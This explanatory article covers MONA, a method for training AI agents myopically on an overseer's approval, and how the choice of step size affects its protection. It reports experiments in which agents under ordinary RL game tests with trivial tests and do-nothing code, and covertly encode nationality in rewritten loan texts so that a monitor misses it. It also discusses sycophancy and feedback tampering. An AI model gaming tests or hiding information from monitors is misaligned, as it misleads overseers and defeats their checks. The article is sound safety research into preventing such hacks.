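# Choosing the Step Size When Training Agents Myopically on Approval

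## Reward hacking, approval and short-sighted training

Myopic training on approval is a proposed way of training AI agents one step at a time. An overseer, which may be a person, a model or a combination of the two, judges how useful each step looks for the rest of the task. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour in that step based on this judgment and the step's immediate results, and ignores the results of later steps. This is meant to keep agents from learning schemes that start in one step and produce reward in another. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gave the idea its current form and name, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The protection against such schemes depends on the step size, which is how much the agent does in one step and which the developer has to choose.

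### Reward and return

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a numerical reward $r(s,a)$. For a language-model agent, the state is roughly the text in its context, and the action is the text it produces, which may include commands to other software. A step ends when a reward arrives or when the environment responds with something the agent can base its next behaviour on. One full run of a task is a trajectory, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Designers often discount this sum by multiplying a reward that arrives $k$ steps later by $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that distant rewards count less.

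Ordinary RL trains each action on the return of the whole remaining trajectory. In state $s_i$ it favours the policy $\pi$ (the rule that maps states to actions) that satisfies

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \Big( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big] \Big).$$

The first term is the reward for the action itself. The second is the expected reward from everything the action makes possible, up to the last step $T$.

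Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task has two steps and the agent has two options in the first. Option A gives an immediate reward of 0.8 and leads to a position worth 0.5 in the second step. Option B gives 0.7 and leads to a position worth 1.0. Without discounting, the returns are 1.3 for A and 1.7 for B, so ordinary RL makes B more likely even though A has the higher immediate reward. Nobody has to know why B is better or explain it to the agent. Much of the power of RL comes from this ability to credit actions for later results, such as a sacrifice early in a chess game for the win many moves later.

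### Reward hacking

The same mechanism works equally well when the later reward is a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues define reward hacking as behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. In chess, the reward can match the designer's intention exactly because the rules determine who has won. For conversation or general computer use, a designer can only approximate what they want with a score, and an agent that optimizes the score hard will tend to find behaviour that scores well but that the designer does not want.

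Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step from multi-step reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, an undesired action receives a high reward within its own step. Their example is sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what they already believe and the users rate the answer highly. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy achieves a high return over several steps, at least two of which were needed together for that return, with none of them enough alone. For instance, an agent that must write tests for a program and then the program itself can write correct but trivially easy tests, and then code that passes them without solving the problem. The hack needs both steps because good tests would have exposed the bad code, and easy tests gain the agent nothing until it writes code to match.

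Developers today mostly deal with reward hacking by noticing bad behaviour and changing the reward so that it no longer rewards that behaviour. Noticing becomes harder over many steps, because the number of possible sequences grows, early actions can spoil the evaluation of later ones, and the agent can drift into situations that no human has met before. MONA is therefore designed to turn the problem of multi-step hacks into the problem of single-step hacks, which is presumed to be easier. In the paper's accompanying blog post, *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah state two assumptions behind this approach. They assume that people can evaluate single actions more easily than long trajectories, and that single-step hacks are typically less dangerous. Both assumptions are plausible for short steps, but neither is obviously true when an agent works alone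 for a day in a single step.

### Approval-directed agents

The remedy predates language-model agents. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described its core in *Approval directed agents* (2014), using an artificial agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give if he considered the action at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

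A goal-directed agent ranks actions by the results it expects. In chess, it looks for moves that win, even if nobody can see why they win, whereas Arthur looks for moves that Hugh would think good. An action must therefore look good to both of them, so Arthur's decisions can be no better than the less able of the two could make. Christiano accepts this limit but argues that it is less severe than it seems. Hugh's deliberation is hypothetical, so Arthur can act in a moment on a prediction of what Hugh would conclude after hours of work with assistants and powerful computers. In a related essay on the website Arbital, Christiano adds that overseers need not be quite as clever as the systems they use, as long as they can work out in days whether a decision the machine made in seconds was sound. He also acknowledges a drawback of all such designs, which is that they "only have as much foresight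 as the user".

Approval in this sense already reflects expected consequences, because Hugh should rate one action higher than another if he expects it to turn out better. The size of the ratings matters as well as their order. Christiano imagines Arthur deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur believes that the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Hugh should instead mark down risky behaviour for being risky, or make the rating for a collapse so low that even a small chance of one outweighs the time saved.

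Christiano's case for the safety of approval-directed agents rests on how they fail. If Hugh, the overseer, is apathetic and rates carelessly, then Arthur, the agent, will work half-heartedly, and Hugh will probably notice, whereas a capable goal-directed agent given a slightly wrong goal has reason to hide the error. Christiano did not test this argument experimentally. He also left open whether an approval-directed agent could be as useful as a goal-directed one, and whether anyone could build a capable one without goal-directed behaviour arising inside it. He thought the second question was probably the most important to follow up.

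Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into a learning algorithm in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. They write approval as a function $\delta(s,a)$ that is higher for actions the human prefers in state $s$. Since $\delta$ already reflects long-term consequences, they use it as the reward and set the discount $\gamma$ to 0, which removes all later rewards from the return. Their theory assumes that the human knows the environment well enough for the most approved action to have the highest expected return.

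Setting $\gamma$ to 0 did not solve the problem that most concerned Uesato and colleagues, which was tampering with feedback. Suppose an agent can press a button that raises its own feedback score. The false score is part of the immediate reward for pressing the button, so even a fully myopic agent learns to press it. Uesato and colleagues therefore sampled two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent carries out one, and the training uses the human's approval of the other. Under their assumption that tampering shifts the scores of all actions equally, this removes the incentive to tamper. The example matters for choosing a step size because it shows that a hack can take just one step.

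### The MONA objective

MONA keeps the task's own reward, adds approval to it, and drops everything that comes later:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \big( r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a) \big).$$

Here $r^I$ is the instantaneous reward, for what the action achieves in its own step. David Lindner, a co-author of the paper, said in an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that this term will often be zero in the middle of a task, when there is no outcome yet to reward. The other term, $r^A$, is the non-myopic approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. In practice one score may contain both, and MONA does not try to separate them in its experiments with language models.

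The overseer must give $r^A$ without observing what the action goes on to cause, since otherwise later rewards would re-enter the objective through the approval. MONA is stricter on this point than Christiano's proposal, which listed "the benefit of hindsight" among the resources Hugh might use.

The two options from before show what the extra term does. Without approval, a myopic agent learns A, because A's immediate reward is 0.8 and B's is 0.7. Now suppose that B is honest groundwork, such as reading the documentation before writing code. The overseer sees the point of it and gives B an approval of 0.4 and A one of 0.1. B's total is then 1.1 and A's is 0.9, so the agent learns B. Suppose instead that B prepares a hack, and that its later reward of 1.0 comes from a corrupted evaluation. An overseer who sees no particular use in B gives it 0.1 as well, so B's total is 0.8 and A's is still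 0.9, and the agent learns A. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise the hack, as long as the preparation for it doesn't look especially valuable. If the preparation does look valuable to the overseer, the agent learns it despite being myopic.

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two sources of foresight. Ordinary RL has "foresight-via-optimization", in which the training procedure passes later rewards back to earlier actions and so finds which early actions lead to high reward, including actions that nobody understands. "Foresight-via-reward" enters when the person who sets the reward thinks about the future and gives more reward to actions that seem likely to help. Developers can use both, and many do. MONA permits only foresight-via-reward, so its training encourages long-range behaviour only if the overseer could see beforehand that it would be useful.

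"Myopic" describes the training procedure and does not imply that the resulting agent considers only its next step. Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of one, yet they produce coherent paragraphs. Similarly, removing the incentive for a behaviour does not rule it out. The MONA paper claims only that the training does not reward an agent for preparing a multi-step hack, not that the agent will never carry one out.

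### Why rewarding each step is not enough

A method that gives a reward at every step is not necessarily myopic. Such methods are usually called process supervision, in contrast to outcome supervision, which rewards only the final result. The meaning of "process supervision" has changed over time.

An early study, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), trained a language model on grade-school math problems, with each line of the solution as a step. Human annotators marked the first line that contained a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a move that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. A second model, the process reward model, learned to predict these marks. In one variant of the training, the researchers treated every line as its own episode, so no line earned credit for the lines that followed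 it. At each step they sampled 96 candidate lines, kept the one with the highest score, and continued from there. They then fine-tuned the model on the lines they had kept.

The best model from this variant gave a wrong final answer on 12.9% of the test problems. A model that learned from whole solutions that the researchers selected with a reward model trained on final answers was wrong on 12.7%, a gap of about three problems in a test set of 1,319. So the short-sighted training reduced accuracy very little here. But a model has few chances to prepare a hack in arithmetic exercises, and Uesato and colleagues note that the narrow dataset kept them from studying certain safety problems.

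As Lindner explained to Filan, some people once used "process supervision" to mean exactly what MONA now denotes, but those who now use the term for training reasoning models typically reward individual steps and still optimize the sum of the rewards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common form of the reward, the logarithm of the estimated probability that a step is correct given the problem and the steps so far. If such rewards go into the ordinary RL objective above, an early step is again credited with the rewards of every later one. One consequence, described in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), is that a model can make up for wrong steps with a few others that score highly.

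*Stop Summation* (2025) describes a case of reward hacking in which a language model learned to produce only "thinking" steps and never solved the problem. Its process reward model scored those steps well, and training summed the scores. The paper's remedy is to let the lowest-scoring step determine the credit instead of the sum. This removed the incentive to accumulate easy points, but it is not myopic, since a bad step late in the solution still affects the credit of earlier steps.

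With a capable agent, combining step rewards with a summed return may even make matters worse. It favours a process that looks good at every step and also achieves a high total, and an agent can do both by hiding whatever produces the total. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues gave the same step rewards to agents under ordinary RL and under MONA, and changed only whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions. In the discussion below the blog post, a co-author says that the choice between judging the process and judging the outcome is nearly independent of the choice of whether training passes rewards backwards in time.

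The same author traces the idea to Christiano, partly through Jonathan Uesato, the first author of both the 2020 and 2022 papers. The writer Holden Karnofsky also discussed "process-based supervision" as a safety measure and, according to *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision*, got the idea mainly from Christiano too. That post now has a note that the idea is also called MONA. The 2025 paper added a formal objective, a clearer distinction from other things called process supervision, and experiments.

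### The open variable

The MONA objective does not restrain what an agent does within a step. If an agent writes a thousand lines of code between one reward and the next, training credits all thousand lines with the reward at the end, and a scheme that begins in line 10 and succeeds in line 900 counts as part of a single action. If a step covers the whole task, there is only one reward, so the sum in the ordinary objective has a single term and the two methods train the same behaviour for the same reward. If a step is one mouse click, the agent can prepare very little within it, but the overseer must judge how much a click contributes to a week's work. A developer has to choose a length between these extremes, and the objective does not indicate which length to choose or how long a step can be before the protection is gone.

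## What counts as one step for a language-model agent

Before choosing a step size, a developer has to know where one step ends and the next begins. Farquhar and colleagues say in a footnote to the MONA paper that a step ends at a reward or at an environment response that the agent can use.

### From tokens to whole tasks

A tool call, such as a search query or a command on a computer, ends a step because the agent reads the result before it continues. A dialogue turn ends one when the user replies. Each token a language model writes depends on the earlier ones, but those are the agent's own output, so a single token is not a step unless the trainer rewards it separately. The same holds for a passage of reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues give a turn of dialogue and a single HTTP call (one request to a web server) as examples of natural step sizes. In their coding experiment, where the agent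 writes tests and then a program, each step was one response of up to 4,096 tokens.

An hour of work fits the definition less well. In his interview with Filan, Lindner suggested letting an agent act for about an hour, instead of a day, and then judging whether it has a good approach to the problem. In an hour, an agent usually reads many tool results, and on a strict reading of the definition each of them ends a step. Lindner's example fits only a looser reading, where the step ends at the reward and includes the earlier tool results. Farquhar and colleagues use the looser reading in an appendix, where two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Under myopic training, the agents learned from one auction at a time, although an auction could last any number of turns.

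The looser reading is the one that matters for incentives, because actions that share a reward share the credit for it, whether or not the agent received information between them. The strict reading still matters for oversight. According to a hypothesis in the same footnote, several steps are harder to evaluate than a single step of similar length, because the agent can react to each response and its behaviour branches. An hour-long step with hundreds of tool calls has the same branching, so it may be as hard to evaluate as a long trajectory, even though it counts as one step under the looser reading.

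### An eight-hour task cut four ways

Suppose an agent has eight hours to find out which of two methods trains the better image classifier and write a report. It makes one tool call every ten seconds, or 2,880 in all. The developer can treat the whole task as one step or divide it into shorter steps.

| Cut | Tool calls per step | What the overseer sees when judging a step | Pairs of calls that share a reward |
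|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step of eight hours | 2,880 | The finished report and the full log | 100% |
| 8 steps of one hour | 360 | The log so far, with an hour of new work, such as a reading of the literature and a plan | 12.5% |
| 32 steps of a quarter of an hour | 90 | The log so far, with a fragment of new work, such as a script that loads the data | 3.1% |
| 2,880 steps of ten seconds | 1 | The log so far and one new command, perhaps with its result | 0% |

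The last column gives the share of the task's roughly 4.1 million pairs of tool calls in which both calls fall into the same step.

Suppose the agent chooses its measure of accuracy in minute 20, cleans the data in minute 50 and obtains its main result in hour six. If the whole task is one step, all three share the reward for the final report, and the overseer has nothing to predict because the work is finished. With one-hour steps, the choice of measure shares its reward with the data cleaning but not with the main result, and the overseer has to judge the first hour without knowing whether the experiment will work. With quarter-hour steps, the choice of measure and the data cleaning are in different steps too. If each tool call is a step, the overseer has to judge how much opening a particular file contributes to a research project. Even then, all the tokens in one call share a reward,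 including any reasoning that leads up to it.

Where each step ends matters as well as how many steps there are. With one-hour steps, two calls made ten seconds apart get separate rewards if the hour ends between them, while the first and last calls of an hour share one. A developer could avoid splitting closely related actions by ending steps at natural breaks in the work, such as after the plan, but the steps would then vary in length.

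Rohin Shah, a co-author of the MONA paper, discussed the lower end of this range in the comments under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues. A commenter had imagined training a computer-using agent on a trillion basic actions of about ten tokens each, with three models using 10,000 tokens to debate every action. Shah replied that ten tokens allow little more than clicking a button, and that he would consider much larger steps, each with room for perhaps 100 such actions. He offered this number as a rough suggestion and did not derive it. With steps that large and debates of the same length, the models would write about ten tokens for each token of action instead of a thousand. In the eight-hour task, 100 calls take just under 17 minutes, so Shah's figure is close to the quarter-hour cut.

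Shah also recommended that the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that loads after a click. He thought this was safe and would prevent careless mistakes, such as approving a click on the wrong link. If each step lasts ten seconds, the overseer sees very little of the outcome and has to predict the rest. A longer step lets the overseer observe more and predict less, because the immediate result of an hour-long step includes everything that happened in that hour.

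### Myopic relative to what?

An agent can only be myopic with respect to some unit. To make this precise, divide a trajectory into $K$ steps, let $R_k$ be the reward for step $k$, approval included, and let $k(t)$ be the step that contains token $t$. In the simplest kind of policy-gradient training, the algorithm changes the probability of each token in proportion to a weight $w_t$. Myopic optimization and ordinary RL use different weights:

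$$w_t^{\text{myopic}} = R_{k(t)}, \qquad w_t^{\text{ordinary}} = \sum_{j=k(t)}^{K} \gamma^{\,j-k(t)} R_j .$$

The reward $R_{k(t)}$ depends on all of step $k(t)$, including what the agent does after token $t$. If a step lasts an hour, the first token gets credit for what the agent achieves in minute 59. Training then gives full weight to consequences within the hour and none to later ones.

The most familiar example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses, a reward model learns their preferences, and the chatbot learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment in language-model training, puts the typical response in early RLHF at about 500 tokens, with a single score for the whole response. Lindner told Filan that current RLHF is "kind of MONA already" because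 it typically optimizes a single response.

RLHF of this kind is myopic between responses. If flattering a user in a chatbot's first message raises the rating of its fifth, the first message gets no credit for that in training. Within a response, RLHF is as far-sighted as ordinary RL, because the opening words get credit for the whole answer's score.

The choice of unit also determines whether a hack takes one step or several. In Farquhar and colleagues' coding experiment, the agent wrote easy tests and then a worthless program in separate responses, so the hack took multiple steps. If the prompt had asked for both in one response, with one reward at the end, the same behaviour would have been a single-step hack, which MONA does not address.

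An agent that receives one score at the end of a day-long run is "one-step" in this sense too, but only in name. A developer could truthfully call its training myopic because it ignores everything after the run, but a reader couldn't tell from that how far ahead the agent learns to plan within the day.

### How current training methods assign credit

Researchers who train language-model agents have written a lot about steps, but mostly to study credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of a long run deserve credit for its success. Zhang collected 69 papers on this problem from January 2024 to July 2026. The terms "step" and "action" refer to quite different units across these papers.

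The usual starting point is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so in the plain version every token of a successful attempt gets a weight of 0.75 and every token of a failed one gets −0.25. *PlanPO* (2026) describes this comparison of complete runs as the common practice for agents. *Self-Credit* (2026) details the standard version, in which each turn consists of a thinking trace, an action and an observation. Only the final answer earns a reward of 0 or 1, and the resulting weight applies equally to all tokens in the run. The turns therefore do not affect how the algorithm distributes credit. In the eight-hour task, this is the first row of the table.

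*GEAR* (2026) treats each token the agent generates as one action and includes the results of tool calls in the state. A run therefore has hundreds of thousands of actions, but a single reward for overall success covers the whole trajectory.

One of the best-known methods with step-level credit comes from Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*. A step here is one complete response, with its reasoning and its action, after which the environment returns a reward and a new state. The method, GiGPO, looks for states that recur across several attempts at the same task and compares the actions that the agent took there. It ranks them by the discounted return up to the last step $T$,

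$$R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t} r_k ,$$

and then adds the GRPO comparison of whole attempts. Rewards flow from later steps to earlier ones through both parts.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with WebShop, a simulated online shop. In one attempt, the agent wrongly clicks on the second item in a list, goes back, clicks on the first item and completes the task. In another, it clicks through to the next page and fails. GiGPO ranks the click on the first item highest, then the click on the second item, then the click on the next page. The second item ranks above the next page because the agent went on to complete the task after clicking on it. Myopic optimization could not have given that click credit for the later success.

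With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GiGPO had a success rate of about 86% in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, compared with 72.8% for GRPO. Performance fell when Feng and colleagues removed either the step comparison or the comparison of whole attempts. Neither result measures how much myopia would hurt performance, because the step comparison alone still uses returns up to the end of the task. To make GiGPO myopic, a developer would have to drop the comparison of whole attempts and replace $R_t$ with the reward for step $t$ alone. When the only reward comes at the end, nearly every step would then score zero, so without approval the agent would learn almost nothing about the early steps.

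Other methods give each turn its own reward but still pass later rewards back to earlier turns. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of agents that search and write reports, describes one called MT-GRPO. It gives an early turn credit for its immediate result, such as the quality of a search, and for part of the final outcome. Zhang describes two more, AgentPRM and SWEET-RL. AgentPRM trains a model to estimate the value of each state as the reward for the turn plus the estimated value of the next state, $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$. Each update passes value back one turn, so a reward at the end eventually affects the estimate for the first turn. SWEET-RL scores each turn with a model that sees the correct answer and the rest of the trajectory during training. These scores would not qualify as approval under MONA, even if the agent optimized them one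 turn at a time, because they depend on what happened after the turn.

In these papers, "step-level" or "turn-level" describes how finely an algorithm divides credit but does not specify how far back a reward reaches. *VETTA* (2026) divides credit further by setting a level for each response and then adjusting it for individual tokens. In a successful ALFWorld run that ended with the agent switching on a lamp, the last response had a weight of 1.875, while the word "desklamp" within it had 2.296. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the full response as a step and mixes two estimates of its credit according to how surprising the response was compared with the average of the completed run.

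Some evidence suggests that turns are a good unit for training. According to Zhang, Turn-PPO, which treats a whole response and the feedback to it as one large action, was more stable and performed better than its baselines in WebShop and the puzzle game Sokoban. Zhang cautions that results from two environments do not show that the turn is a good unit everywhere.

The amount of behaviour in a turn also varies. Feng and colleagues report that an ALFWorld run may have up to 50 steps and over 20,000 tokens, which is roughly 400 tokens per step. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) caps each response at 512 tokens. Zhang reports that agents in one experiment with SWE-bench, where the task is to fix faults in real software, averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, which is about 2,000 tokens per turn. Two developers who both train "one turn at a time" may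 therefore use step sizes that differ by a factor of five.

### Reasoning traces, summaries and subagents

Reasoning models write long traces before they act or answer. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 tokens on problems from a mathematics competition. The model receives no outside response while it reasons, so the whole trace belongs to the same step as the action that follows. Most of a step may therefore be reasoning. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) criticises GiGPO and a similar method for not distinguishing reasoning from action within a step.

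Lindner suggested to Filan that strange passages in a reasoning trace could be a kind of multi-step reward hack, if writing them helps the model get a high reward at the end. The hack is multi-step only if each passage counts as a separate step. If the model gets a single reward after the trace, the whole trace is one step, and myopic training does not remove the incentive to write such passages.

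A developer can make each passage a step by rewarding it separately. In the discussion under the post by Farquhar and colleagues, another commenter proposed showing a human rater a problem, the reasoning so far and two possible next passages. The rater would choose the better passage and mark down leaps they could not follow, even correct ones. Lindner warned that if traces are rewarded for looking good, the unwanted reasoning may continue in a hidden form.

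A long run can exceed the amount of text a model can read at once, and the agent then has to continue from a summary it writes of its earlier work. The summary limits what the agent knows about the past, but it does not by itself end a step. Training can still credit the work before the summary with rewards that come after it.

The second language-model experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows the difference. Under both ordinary RL and MONA, an agent had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. Ordinary RL also rewarded the rewriting for the later decision, and the agent learned to covertly encode the nationality in the text. MONA treated the rewriting as a step with its own reward, and the agent did not learn to do this.

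In the eight-hour task, it might be convenient to end a step when the agent writes a summary, since the overseer can then read much of what the agent will carry forward in one text. But the agent may also have left files on the computer that the summary doesn't cover, and Zhang points out that the contents of a file system are visible only through explicit commands.

Subagents make step size harder to measure. A lead agent may send a subagent a short instruction and wait for its report. For the lead agent, this is a single tool call, and the report is the environment's response. But the subagent may have worked for an hour and made hundreds of calls to produce it. If training credits both agents with the final score of the whole task, all of that work shares one reward. If the subagent instead receives a separate reward for its report, and nothing that happens later affects that reward, its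 hour of work is a separate step.

The overseer who approves the instruction may know little about what will follow from it. Filan raised a similar case, in which an agent sets up another optimizer, such as a program or a company, and the overseer can check its specification but cannot foresee how it will meet that specification. Lindner answered that such approval in effect grants the outcome reward in advance, and that a designer of approval signals has to avoid this. Subagents can also work in parallel. If the lead agent makes one call that starts ten subagents, and each works for an hour, they do ten hours of work in that call, so a developer who limits steps by time has to count the subagents' time.

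## How a step boundary removes the incentive to prepare later reward hacks

The optimization horizon $h$ is the number of consecutive steps whose rewards count when training adjusts one action. In its basic form, MONA sets $h = 1$. Farquhar and colleagues implemented this for neural networks with a small change to ordinary RL. They let the agent finish the whole task, split the record of the run into one-step episodes, added approval to each step's reward if the reward did not already include it, and then ran the usual update. The agent still learns from the later steps, but their rewards do not affect how likely it becomes to repeat its earlier actions.

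Training therefore reinforces an action that prepares a hack only if the action scores well in its own step. In the coding task, the agent writes tests and then a program that has to pass them. The test score counts a tenth as much as the code score. With invented scores, two ways of writing tests might compare as follows.

| Tests in step 1 | Weighted test reward | Code reward in step 2 | Total |
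|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.095 | 0.600 | 0.695 |
| Trivial | 0.090 | 1.000 | 1.090 |

Ordinary RL trains the test-writing on the total reward, so it favours trivial tests by 0.395. MONA trains it on the test reward alone, so it favours thorough tests by 0.005. Under MONA, the agent's incentive to write thorough tests depends entirely on that small difference. If both kinds of tests scored 0.090, MONA would favour neither, and if trivial tests scored slightly higher, MONA would train the agent to write them.

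### The causal argument

Farquhar and colleagues make the argument precise with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes represent the agent's decision, things that can happen (such as states of the environment), and utilities (the quantities that training maximizes). An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a node if it could get more utility by controlling that node directly. In 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues published a test for this incentive that requires only the graph. A diagram with a single decision admits the incentive on a node $X$ exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to a utility node.

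Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper applies this test to the action $a_i$ in step $i$ of a task with $T$ steps. Under ordinary RL, the agent has a control incentive on every state and every reward from step $i$ to step $T$. Under MONA, the agent has a control incentive only on the state $s_i$, the instantaneous reward $r_i^I$ and the approval $r_i^A$. In this diagram, $s_i$ is the state that results from the action, not the state in which the agent chooses it.

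The proof consists of following the arrows. Under ordinary RL, all rewards from step $i$ onwards are utilities, and for each of them there is a chain

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \cdots \to s_j \to r_j .$$

In ordinary RL, every later state and reward lies on a causal path from the agent's action to its utility, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. Under MONA, the only utilities for $a_i$ are $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$, and the action affects both only through $s_i$. The action still influences $s_{i+1}$ and everything after it, but no causal path leads from these to either utility, so the agent has no incentive to control them.

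The agent still has an incentive to control its approval for the current step. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes a human rater think an action will turn out well. But the agent has no incentive to make the rater easier to please in the next step, because the next step's approval doesn't count toward the utility of the current action.

The proof also assumes that no arrow runs from later states to the current approval. If the overseer waits to see $s_{i+1}$ before approving $a_i$, the diagram gains the chain $a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to r_i^A$, and the agent again has an incentive to control $s_{i+1}$. Shah's advice to show the overseer the page that loads after a click is consistent with this assumption because that page is part of $s_i$.

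The theorem holds for steps of any length. If a step lasts an hour, $s_i$ is the state at the end of the hour, and the agent has an incentive to use the whole hour to shape that state. Moving the boundary changes which events the theorem covers, but not the proof.

Farquhar and colleagues explain in an appendix that the theorem does not rule out hacks that span several steps. The preparation might happen to earn a high reward in its own step, and the agent could then exploit the resulting situation. They consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such hacks.

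### Tests and code

The coding experiment trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, on 649 short Python problems. In its first response, the agent wrote ten tests. A fixed copy of the same model checked whether the problem allowed each test's input and whether the expected output was correct. A test earned 1 point if it met both conditions and 0.3 if it met only one, and the score was the average over all tests. The grader's instructions did not mention coverage, which is how much of the problem the tests exercise.

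In its second response, the agent wrote the program and earned the fraction of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 per character of code. Under these weights, the agent loses little by neglecting the tests. Even if the tests' score fell from 1 to 0, its reward would drop by only 0.1, as much as when its program fails one test in ten.

Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with each method, using different random seeds. The agents trained with ordinary RL reached a higher measured reward than the MONA agents, but their programs did badly on held-out tests, where the MONA agents did better. The MONA agents' lower measured reward is expected, because MONA does not maximize total reward.

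The transcripts show the hack developing. After 300 to 400 updates, both methods had produced better programmers, but the two agents' tests already differed. For a problem about capitalizing the first and last letter of every word, the agent under ordinary RL tested only single words and an empty string. The MONA agent also tested whole sentences, single letters and a string containing only a space.

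After about 500 updates, the hack was obvious. On a list-sorting problem, the agent trained with ordinary RL wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Later in training, the programs written under ordinary RL returned a constant.

The length penalty probably made the hack more attractive. For typical programs, the penalty came to between 0.2 and 1.0, as much as failing two to ten of the ten tests, although Farquhar and colleagues describe it as small. An agent that writes trivial tests can pass all of them with a very short program and so also avoid most of the penalty. The penalty was still useful because it discouraged programs that hard-coded the expected answers.

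The prompt also told the agent that it was a bad programmer whose task was to write an incorrect solution. The researchers did this because Gemini's earlier training had left almost no room for improvement on such problems. With an ordinary prompt, agents still learned the hack under ordinary RL but not under MONA, and MONA taught them nothing new. The gain on held-out tests therefore shows that MONA could restore an ability that the prompt had suppressed, but it is weaker evidence that MONA can teach a model a new one.

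### Loan decisions

In the loan experiment, the hack is hiding information from a monitor. Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications themselves. They labelled an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" otherwise, and then flipped 30% of the labels at random. After that, they gave every applicant labelled "accept" one nationality and every applicant labelled "reject" another. Nationality therefore predicts the label in 100% of cases, while cash flow predicts it in 70%.

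A decision earns 1 if it matches the label and −1 otherwise. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$, while one that uses it can reach 1. The researchers treat 0.4 as the better outcome because the task is to decide without regard to nationality.

The agent was again Gemini 1.5 Flash. A frozen copy of the model monitored the rewritten application on which the agent based its decision, rating it from 0 to 10 for any mention of or allusion to nationality. Each point reduced the agent's reward by 0.1.

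Across five seeds per method, MONA agents scored about 0.4. Agents trained with ordinary RL scored well above that, and close to perfect according to the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues. The monitor's penalties did not distinguish the two groups, averaging below 0.002 under both methods.

To check whether nationality caused the decisions, the researchers swapped the nationality in each application and kept everything else the same, including the label. An agent that ignores nationality should do as well as before. Reward fell sharply for the agents trained with ordinary RL but barely changed for the MONA agents. So the ordinary RL agents had encoded nationality in the rewritten text in a form that the monitor missed.

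The monitor's penalty did little to cause this. When Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed its sign in one experiment, so that the agent earned more for discussing nationality, the agent under ordinary RL still concealed the information. They suspect that Gemini tended not to mention nationality even before training, and that this shaped what it tried. The experiment thus shows that a reward in the second step can teach an agent to encode information covertly in the first, but not that the penalty drove the agent to do so.

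A sceptic could ask whether this hack really needed both steps. Perhaps the agent only learned to write texts that would sway any reader, and its own decisions hardly changed. To find out, the researchers gave the agents' texts to a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had not gone through the loan training, and let it decide. They then calculated how much of the agent's reward depended on making the decision itself:

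$$\text{learned decision advantage} = \frac{R_{\text{agent}} - R_{\text{frozen}}}{R_{\text{agent}}} .$$

For MONA, the advantage was about 50%, so if the agent earns 0.4, for example, the frozen model earns about 0.2 from the same texts. Under ordinary RL, the advantage started low and rose to a similar value by the end of training. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the agent trained with ordinary RL first learned a hack that exploited how the model already made decisions and needed little coordination between the steps. They think it later learned a better hack by also learning to read what it had hidden, which somewhat reduced the frozen model's performance.

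MONA agents also had a high advantage, because they wrote neutral texts and then learned to make good decisions from them. A high advantage alone therefore does not show hacking. Only swapping the nationalities distinguishes hacking from learned good decisions.

Farquhar and colleagues call the early hack "single-step" because the second step needed hardly any training. The hack's reward still arrived after the decision, past the step boundary, so MONA removes the incentive for this hack as well. This protection failed when they computed the approval from a frozen model's decisions, because the approval then reflected the later reward.

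### Indifference and prior habits

Cutting off later rewards explains why MONA agents had no incentive to write trivial tests, but not why they wrote thorough ones. Filan pressed Lindner on this point in their interview. If the grader considers only correctness, trivial and thorough tests both earn full marks. MONA then gives the agent no reason to prefer either, and the outcome depends on what the model already tends to write. Filan doubted that this tendency could be trusted, since trivial tests are the shortest and simplest to write.

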